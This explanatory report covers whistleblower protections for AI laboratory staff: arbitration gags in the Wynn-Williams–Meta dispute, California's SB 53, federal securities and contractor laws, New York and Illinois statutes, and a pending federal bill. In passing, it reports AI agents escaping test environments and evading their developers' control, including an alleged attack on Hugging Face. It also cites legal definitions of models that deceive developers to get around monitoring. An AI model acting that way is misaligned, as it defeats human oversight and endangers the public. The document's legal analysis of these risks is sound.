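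Companies can usually insist on private arbitration as well. The parties pay a private arbitrator to decide the case, the hearing is normally closed, and courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds. An arbitration clause doesn't stop the SEC or the labour board from bringing its own case, but it often prevents the employee's claim from reaching a judge and jury.

The main recent exception is the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act of 2021, or EFAA, which lets a person with a harassment claim choose court even if she earlier agreed to arbitrate. Courts have kept to its limits. A former Meta employee sued for retaliation after complaining about the company's treatment of women, and a New York federal judge sent her case to arbitration because she had not alleged sexual harassment, according to Mealey's *Meta’s Motion To Compel Arbitration Granted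 In Civil Rights Act ‘Retaliation’ Suit* (2025). In July 2026 a federal appeals court also sent to arbitration the case of a former Netflix employee who said the company fired her for objecting to a sexually charged office. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Netflix Harassment Suit Belongs In Arbitration* reports that her dispute had begun before the EFAA took effect. An engineer fired over a safety report could not use the EFAA without a harassment claim. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar employers from making staff waive its protections, and the EU's whistleblower directive already has a similar ban.

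### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, tests many of these rules on one contract. She says the company, then called Facebook, dismissed her in 2017 while she was gathering evidence of sexual harassment by a senior executive. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that her accusations are false.

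Wynn-Williams's severance agreement barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and sent disputes to arbitration, according to her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing that presents her side. The agreement allowed her to express good-faith opinions as part of later work, provided they were not disparaging. Meta also agreed not to disparage her. *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Meta later emphasised in court that she had accepted $780,000 in return for signing.

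Wynn-Williams filed a complaint with the SEC in April 2024 and another with the Department of Justice in March 2025. Meta asked for an emergency arbitration on 7 March 2025, four days before her memoir, *Careless People*, went on sale. She did not attend the hearing, and says that Meta sent the notice to an email address she had not used for years. On 12 March the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, stop criticising Meta and retract her earlier critical comments as far as she could.

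Her publisher, Macmillan, kept selling and promoting the memoir after the order, and it became a bestseller. Macmillan had told the arbitrator that it was not bound by an agreement it had never signed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025). A Meta spokesman said the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory" book should never have been published. Macmillan replied that the order made no reference to the book's claims, Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* reported. Meta could win on a non-disparagement clause without proving that anything in the book was false.

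When the emergency arbitrator refused to lift the order on 31 March, he also suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with American or European legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. Nine days later she testified at a Senate hearing. Rule 21F-17 would not have protected the informal discussions, since it covers only communications with the SEC.

Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach, plus other damages and her proceeds from book sales that it attributes to the breaches. Sixteen breaches would cost her $800,000, more than the company paid her to sign. In March 2026 Meta also asked the arbitrator who had taken over the case to penalise her $1,500 per violation for several public appearances. She says she avoided mentioning Meta or the book at those events. The arbitrator warned her that appearing at any event would break the order if she should know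 that the book would be on sale there and that her presence would probably encourage sales. That May she sat through a panel discussion at the Hay Festival in Wales without speaking.

She sued Meta in federal court in California on 25 June 2026, according to *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026). She argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech prevents a court from issuing such a broad order, and that the arbitration rules in her contract allow an arbitrator to order only what a court could. But people can agree by contract to limit what they say, and Meta argues that she took the money and agreed to arbitrate. She also invoked the EFAA, arguing that her dispute with Meta over her disclosures arose years after the agreement.

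Most of the other rules apply poorly to her case. As a company director, she was probably a supervisor or manager, which would exclude her from the labour law, although her motion cites a 2024 labour board case that found a milder clause in another Meta separation agreement unlawful. The Speak Out Act covers only clauses agreed to before the dispute arose, and she says the harassment came before she signed. California's separation rule took its present form in 2022, five years after her agreement.

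She also relied on Meta's public statements. According to the motion, the company told shareholders in 2022 that it did not enforce non-disparagement clauses to prevent discussion of unlawful workplace conduct. Her lawyers read this as a promise never to enforce such clauses, but the statement they describe covers only unlawful workplace conduct, and much of her book concerns other matters, such as Facebook's plans for China. Google DeepMind's former staff depend on a similar assurance about the lifetime clause, and they too might later have to argue about what the assurance covers.

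On 4 September 2026 the judge ruled that Wynn-Williams had waited too long. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge found she had waived her challenge by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year before suing. That reason leaves open whether such a broad gag is lawful. It also means that an employee in her position should take advice about going to court as soon as the company starts an arbitration. The full hearing before the arbitrator was due in October 2026, and no outcome is publicly known. In early December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described her as still living under the order.

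In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would free victims of crime or workplace harassment to speak to anyone despite an NDA. Wynn-Williams called for a wider ban that would also cover existing agreements and argued that people inside AI companies need to be able to raise the alarm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Burnham's plan, as described there, would not help an engineer who wants to warn about a dangerous model.

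### One clause, five listeners

Suppose an engineer who supervises nobody leaves a private laboratory in California in December 2026. Her separation agreement contains this term: "The employee will never disclose confidential information to any third party, or criticise the company, whether truthfully or not." She has trade-secret test results showing that a new model can plan cyberattacks. In one version of the case, she reasonably suspects that the company lied to investors about those results. In the other, the company has broken no law.

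| May she tell... | If she suspects fraud on investors | If the danger is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| a regulator? | Yes. Rule 21F-17 protects a report to the SEC, and she may include the results if she gives them in confidence and solely to report the fraud. | None of the US rules above protects her. SB 53 may, if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic. |
| a lawyer? | Yes, including the results, in confidence and solely to report the fraud. | Yes, for advice on her contract. The trade secret immunity would not cover the results. |
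| Congress? | Yes, if it compels her to testify. In a voluntary, confidential talk the immunity probably covers the results, but the company might still sue under the contract. | Yes, if it compels her to testify. A voluntary talk is risky. |
| a safety non-profit? | Not the results. California's rule on unlawful acts might protect the allegation itself. | No. |
| a journalist? | Not the results. The allegation has the same uncertain protection as with the non-profit. | No, unless she and her colleagues are speaking about their own working conditions. |

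## What does California's law protect?

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects laboratory staff in certain jobs who report a danger, even if it breaks no law. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Its whistleblower rules, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state Labor Code, add to the older section 1102.5, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law.

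### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener made a first attempt in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Employees could have reported non-compliance to the state's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it applied strict rules to the most expensive models regardless of their use and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

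Newsom then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which suggested that lawmakers consider extending protection beyond reports of legal violations. Wiener's second bill adopted that suggestion and replaced most of SB 1047's safety requirements with duties to publish and report. The legislature narrowed the bill further to meet opponents' concerns, with late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

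### Which companies and employees the Act covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a safety framework.

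In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That list is probably out of date, because companies keep training larger models. Companies also seldom publish how much computing power they use, so an employee may not know whether the Act applies to her employer.

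A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
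- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

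The 50-person and billion-dollar figures measure the size of the possible harm. The Act sets no minimum probability beyond the words "foreseeable and material". Suppose one plan has a 2% chance of causing $3 billion in damage, while another is certain to cause $900 million. The first plan's expected damage is $60 million, far less than the second's, but only the first could be a catastrophic risk.

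The Act also defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

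A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", whether or not such an incident has happened.

It is unclear who belongs to that group. A broad reading by the Institute for Law & AI includes anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow reading includes only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

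### What each group may report

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, and she does not have to identify a broken law. She may also report that the developer has violated the Act's own rules on publishing and reporting. In both cases, she must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

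Everyone else relies on section 1102.5. SB 53 is a state law, so any employee may report a breach of it as a violation. This gives ordinary employees more to report than before, because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. Bommasani and colleagues gave releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy as an example of a risk that might break no law. Such a release is now a violation if the policy is part of a large frontier developer's published framework.

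Employees can also report that their company:

- released a new model without the required transparency report;
- failed to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours when the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

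A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it does not violate the Act by breaking a voluntary safety framework.

| | Covered employee | Any other employee |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected by section 1107.1 | Not protected by either section |
| Breach of SB 53 | Protected by both sections | Protected by section 1102.5 |
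| Contracts that prevent a protected report | Banned by section 1107.1 | No ban in SB 53. Section 1102.5 bans company rules and policies that do this |
| Anonymous channel at a large frontier developer | Required | Not expressly required |

### Who may receive the report

The California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025) lists four recipients for a covered employee's report: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. However, neither section protects a covered employee who reports to that office a danger that breaks no law.

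The Act doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may exclude members of Congress. Neither section expressly protects a report to a journalist or an outside safety organisation, even if the danger is imminent.

The external channels offer some confidentiality, so the institute is only partly right to criticise them for lacking it. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and existing law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. Members of the public can't obtain covered employees' reports through a public records request, but the Attorney General may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

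Federal trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't protect a covered employee who sends the Attorney General secret test results about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 forbids her employer to retaliate but doesn't include a similar immunity. If the company sued her, a court might have to decide whether the lawsuit was itself retaliation. She would run less risk by describing the danger without attaching the results.

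### Silencing contracts and the anonymous channel

A frontier developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1107.1, or enter into one that prevents her from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. An exit agreement that barred all disclosures to third parties, with no exception for the Attorney General, would probably break this rule. Someone who reports only after leaving is in a weaker position, because the text refers to employees and doesn't mention former ones.

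The company must tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in the workplace and send an equivalent one to remote staff, or give each covered employee a written notice every year and have her acknowledge it. A signed acknowledgement may later help an employee show that the company considered her covered.

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. They must update the employee each month on the investigation and any actions taken in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

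An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe that her report is true. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported concern may therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes her. The Institute for Law & AI points out that nothing expressly stops a company from trying to find out who she is. If only a few people can use the channel, the company may be able to guess. The Act requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't prevent a company from assigning it to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. How well the channels work depends largely on company policies.

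### Suing the company, and who collects the fines

A lawsuit under section 1107.1 follows the two-step standard of proof that Ganz and Koch recommend. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must justify that action by clear and convincing evidence. The burden of proof shifts in a similar way in lawsuits under section 1102.5.

The employee can also ask for a court order while her case is pending. She needs to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider whether the company's action would deter her colleagues from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. For an employee who depends on a work visa, an order that keeps her in her job could matter more than money she wins years later.

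The money she could win is less certain. Section 1107.1 allows a court to award attorney's fees to a successful employee but doesn't mention back pay, lost equity or other damages. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects this omission to lead to more litigation over what an employee can recover. The Institute for Law & AI, however, writes that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages. The statute gives that view some support because it preserves the remedies available under other California laws. It has no rule on arbitration, so a company could still try to move the claim out of court.

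The $1 million penalty is separate from the employee's claim and does not apply to retaliation. A large frontier developer can owe up to that amount for each violation of its duties to publish, report, avoid misleading statements and follow its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the Act gives the whistleblower no share.

The state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation. That is 0.002% of the revenue of a company that barely qualifies as large. The institute doubts that such a fine would deter anyone and considers a lawsuit by the employee a more serious threat. A whistleblower who wants to hold a company accountable for retaliation will therefore probably have to sue it herself.

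### A skipped test and a dangerous plan

An interpretability researcher studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. One such researcher might work for a large frontier developer in California but not on its safety team.

An AI company promises in its published framework to test each new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. An employee learns that managers skipped the test to meet a deadline. She writes to the Attorney General, and the company dismisses her.

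She has a strong claim under section 1102.5, even if she isn't a covered employee, because the company broke a promise that SB 53 required it to keep and the Attorney General's office is a government agency. She doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. If the company also published a statement that it had run the test, she could report that as a second violation. The company's best legal defence might be the wording of its framework. If it promised to run tests "where appropriate", it could argue that it kept its promise, although she needs only reasonable cause to believe that it didn't.

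Suppose instead that the company plans to give a new model unsupervised access to thousands of outside computer systems. The framework permits this, and no other law forbids it. She reasonably believes that the model could launch a cyberattack by itself and cause $2 billion in damage. She sends the Attorney General a letter about the plan, and again the company dismisses her.

Section 1102.5 no longer helps her, because she has no violation to report. Section 1107.1 protects her only if she is a covered employee. Her best argument relies on the fourth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If her job includes using interpretability tools to detect such deception, she can say she is responsible for assessing that risk. If she instead studies how models represent grammar, the argument is much weaker.

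The researcher could ask a colleague on the safety team to make the report instead. Section 1107.1 would protect the colleague if her evidence gave him reasonable cause to believe the danger existed, but it would not protect her if the company punished her for telling him.

### The dispute over contractors and thresholds

Removing contractors from the law's protections leaves out people whom companies hire specifically to find dangers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws, and auditors lose protection if they work for third parties. The committee listed the change among those made to address opponents' concerns. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really employees, but a tester may have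 to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled.

Limiting reports of lawful danger to covered employees has a clearer justification. The institute criticizes the limit but accepts that these employees are probably best placed to assess the risks, which should make reports better informed. But the limit excludes people who discover a danger by accident. For example, an engineer who maintains the company's servers might notice that a model has reached systems it should not be able to reach, when the team responsible for the risk has not.

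Luskin calls the definition of covered employees unprecedented and argues that staff should be able to report less dramatic harm to the public. The institute adds that the threshold is hard to apply to new and uncertain risks, so employees who can't tell whether a danger is large enough may stay silent. Under the single-incident rule, a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate accidents could also fall outside the definition.

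The institute also argues that the Act never covers a human-directed cyberattack, however large. That may go too far, because if a criminal gave a model one instruction and then left it to attack a power grid by itself, a court could find that the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

The committee defended the threshold by drawing on Bommasani and colleagues' advice to concentrate on risks beyond those of earlier technologies. It argued that a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making a new pathogen. This is a reason to single out certain kinds of harm, but not a reason to include a risk to 51 people and exclude a risk to 50.

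Business groups, by contrast, objected that the bill protected too many kinds of reports. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it, and argued that it rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. They wanted the law to protect only reports of illegal conduct, because researchers often disagree about what is risky and "specific and substantial danger" is open to interpretation. They also argued that existing law was enough, citing the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act and California's protection for reports of unsafe working conditions. But Sarbanes-Oxley mainly concerns fraud and the California protection concerns the safety of workers, so neither would help an employee who reports a danger to the public that breaks no law.

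The same groups raised concerns about trade secrets, but they objected to the reports that companies themselves must file. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The groups feared that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain these summaries, though the Act requires the office to restrict access to them. The whistleblower sections protect only reports made to the company itself or to public authorities, which limits the danger to trade secrets. The objection is therefore much weaker against those sections than against a law that protected disclosures to the press.

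Anthropic supported the bill and listed its "clear whistleblower protections" among its benefits. It argued that without common rules, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The business groups objected that a revenue threshold ignores small companies with dangerous models. That criticism applies to the framework duties but not to the ban on retaliation, which covers every frontier developer regardless of revenue.

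### Lawsuits and state action in 2026

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). He alleges that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected his proposals for safety measures and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment (The Spokesman-Review, *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*).

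Kim lost his job more than three months before SB 53 took effect, so he will probably have to rely on older law. His complaint therefore ties his concerns to violations of law, as section 1102.5 requires. He alleges that he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI could reply that he was predicting violations and had none to report. A covered employee who gave a similar warning about weapons today could avoid that argument by presenting the danger as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

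OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, after the Act took effect. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Neither section covers disclosures to METR, which had investigated the July attack on Hugging Face.

Korbak believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. That account fits the Act better, because section 1107.1 could protect those warnings if he was a covered employee, gave them to his managers, and reasonably believed they revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. OpenAI denies Korbak's account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of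 trust’*, it said its investigation had also found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described.

Around the start of October 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the Hugging Face attack and invited anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office then repeated the invitation.

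California's case against OpenAI shows why the state needs insiders. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

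An OpenAI employee who answers Bonta's invitation would be reporting to an eligible recipient under both sections. She would still need reasonable cause to believe that her information revealed a violation or, if she is a covered employee, a catastrophic danger. The lawsuit makes reasonable cause to believe there was a violation easier to show, because the state has already alleged violations. A contractor with the same information would have no protection under either section.

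Before the attack, the same employee would have had a harder case. An agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company fits the conduct described in the definition of catastrophic risk. But a covered employee who warned the Attorney General in June would also have needed reasonable grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who wasn't covered would have needed a violation to report. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but under SB 53 that is a violation only if the policies were part of its published framework.

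Bonta is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. He seeks court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

The Institute for Law & AI had warned that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a danger that breaks no specific law. The nuisance claim could give him a way to act on such reports in future, if a court accepts that unsafe testing can be a public nuisance. From 1 January 2027, he must publish anonymised annual figures on the reports he has reviewed from covered employees, which will give the first official indication of how much they use the law.

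## What protects staff elsewhere in the United States, and what would Congress add?

An engineer at a laboratory's New York or Seattle office usually cannot rely on California's laws. Congress has passed no whistleblower law for AI, so she has to rely on a federal law written for another purpose, if one covers her concern, or on the laws of the state where she works.

### When a safety problem is also fraud

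Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The Act protects employees of companies that must file public reports with the SEC, and employees of those companies' consolidated subsidiaries. Companies listed on US exchanges must file these reports. An employee may report what she reasonably believes is securities, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. She may tell a federal agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate.

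A report that a company falsely told investors its model had passed a safety test probably fits this list, but a warning that the model is dangerous does not. The SEC has already treated false claims about AI as deception of investors. According to Legal 500, it settled charges against two investment advisers over "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. A false claim about safety would likewise have to be important to investors, not just to the public.

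The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money and more time, but only to employees who have reported to the SEC. They can go straight to federal court, usually have at least three years to do so, and can win double back pay. The Act also covers private companies, because they too can defraud people who buy their shares.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, was fired after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. He argued that he was protected by a clause covering disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, which include internal ones, and the SEC's rules supported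 his reading. The Court ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. It added that the clause still protects an employee who reports to both the SEC and her manager if the company punishes her for telling the manager.

An engineer who wants Dodd-Frank's protection must therefore write to the SEC before the company acts against her. If she reports a suspected fraud on investors, her federal protection is as follows:

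| | Company punishes her for telling only her manager | Company punishes her for a written report to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Private laboratory | Neither Act | Dodd-Frank |
| Listed laboratory | Sarbanes-Oxley | Both Acts |

### What changes when a laboratory lists its shares

Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement for a planned share offering on 26 October 2026, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sarbanes-Oxley normally begins to cover staff when the registration takes effect and the company has to file regular reports, not when the statement is published. Google DeepMind's US staff are already covered through their listed parent, Alphabet, but courts have generally refused to apply the law to people who work abroad.

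Once a company goes public, an employee who reports fraud only to her manager can bring a federal claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if the company retaliates. The company cannot force that claim into arbitration, although courts have let companies do so with Dodd-Frank claims. Her claim is also easier to prove, because the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower need not show that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to its decision.

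A listed laboratory also makes more statements to investors, any of which could be false. But frank warnings make fraud harder to show. Anthropic warned in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an investor could hardly claim the company hid the general danger. An employee alleging fraud would need more specific evidence, such as a test result that contradicts a published claim.

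An employee might also have a case if the company described a risk to investors as hypothetical after it had already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on that basis, because its reports had warned of general security risks without revealing a flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network. An engineer who knows that a model has escaped its test environment could make a similar argument if the company tells investors only that a model might escape.

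### Laboratories with government contracts

Another federal law comes closer to protecting safety warnings. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects employees of federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if they do not identify a broken law. A similar law covers defence contractors. Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), law enforcement or a company official responsible for investigating misconduct.

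In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so this protection could cover many laboratory staff. But it is unclear whether a court would apply it to a danger unrelated to the government's contract, such as a flaw in a consumer model. The law also has exceptions for intelligence work.

### New York and Illinois

Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations and name New York as the exception. Illinois is another.

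Since January 2022, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected workers who report dangers, even if those dangers break no law. It covers current and former employees, and individual contractors, who reasonably believe that an employer's activity is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes agencies, legislatures and police. Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages. Workers have two years to sue. Courts generally require a real connection to New York, so a San Francisco engineer is not covered merely because her company has an office in Manhattan.

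Before going to a public body, the worker must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence, or she reasonably believes her supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

That condition could leave some workers unprotected when they report to the state's Attorney General, Letitia James. In September 2026 she asked workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. A law firm's summary on Mondaq reports that she cited cybersecurity, economic and wider safety risks. The portal does not change section 740, so workers who use it without first telling a supervisor may have to explain which exception applied.

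James also pointed to the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large AI developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents, and she will be able to sue those that do not comply. The Act appears to contain no retaliation rules, but it will help whistleblowers because a breach of these duties will be a violation of law, which they can report under section 740 without having to prove a danger.

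Illinois passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026, but staff there do not need it for protection against retaliation. The state's general Whistleblower Act, under amendments that took effect in January 2025, protects employees who report a danger in good faith to a supervisor or a government agency. An engineer in Chicago can therefore report a dangerous model without showing that the harm would reach SB 53's catastrophic threshold.

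### What the federal bill covers

US Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would give AI staff in every state the same basic protection. It covers two subjects.

The first is an "AI security vulnerability," which is any security lapse that could allow someone to acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means, even if nobody has done so. The technology must match or exceed the state of the art at the time, so weak protection of an old model's weights would not count.

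The second is an "AI violation", which has two forms:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The first form excludes state law, so a breach of SB 53 would not qualify unless it also broke a federal rule or left a danger unaddressed. The second form, the bill's main innovation, is slightly narrower than its supporters suggest. It covers a company's failure to respond to a danger, while Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting employees who disclose the danger itself. A tester who tells her manager about a dangerous result for the first time may have no failure to report yet. A court would probably be reluctant to leave her unprotected, since the bill expressly covers reports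 to managers, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the danger itself to the definition.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors, but the original text already includes them. The bill defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, with no minimum size or computing power, so a hospital that uses AI to sort patients would have to comply, as would a laboratory.

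The pay requirement leaves unpaid advisers with no protection and creates a gap for outside testers. If a testing company employs a red-teamer, it is barred from punishing her for a report. But the laboratory does not pay her directly, so it could argue that it is not her employer and is free to cancel the testing company's contract. She could respond that the cancellation is banned as "indirect" retaliation, but that argument might not succeed.

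Whistleblowers may report to the US Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they may report to a supervisor or to someone they reasonably believe can investigate or act. The list does not include journalists or independent safety organisations.

### Complaints, money and arbitration

A whistleblower would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

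The six-year time limit that Legal 500 mentions applies to lawsuits under the bill. Complaints to the Labor Department must be filed within 90 days of the retaliation, because they follow the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, section 42121(b) of title 49. An employee who spent a year looking for another job before she complained could lose both the complaint and the lawsuit. The same aviation law supplies the two-step standard of proof that Ganz and Koch recommend.

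Under the bill, a successful whistleblower would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. The bill does not mention equity. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, would lose $835,500 if she were out of work for 18 months, including $417,750 in cash. If "back pay" covers only cash, doubling it would give her $835,500 before interest, the same amount she lost. If it also covers equity, she would receive $1,671,000. She could claim the equity as compensatory damages instead, but she would probably have to argue over its value, which is hard to establish at a private company. The bill also has no specific provision for staff whose visas depend on their jobs.

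No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and no agreement could force a whistleblower into arbitration or mediation before she used them. That would settle the question about OpenAI's old exit papers for any report the bill protects. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its terms left other laboratories free to write similar ones. But the bill sets no penalty for including such a clause, so a company could leave it in the contract and hope staff did not know it was void.

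### A dangerous plan that breaks no law

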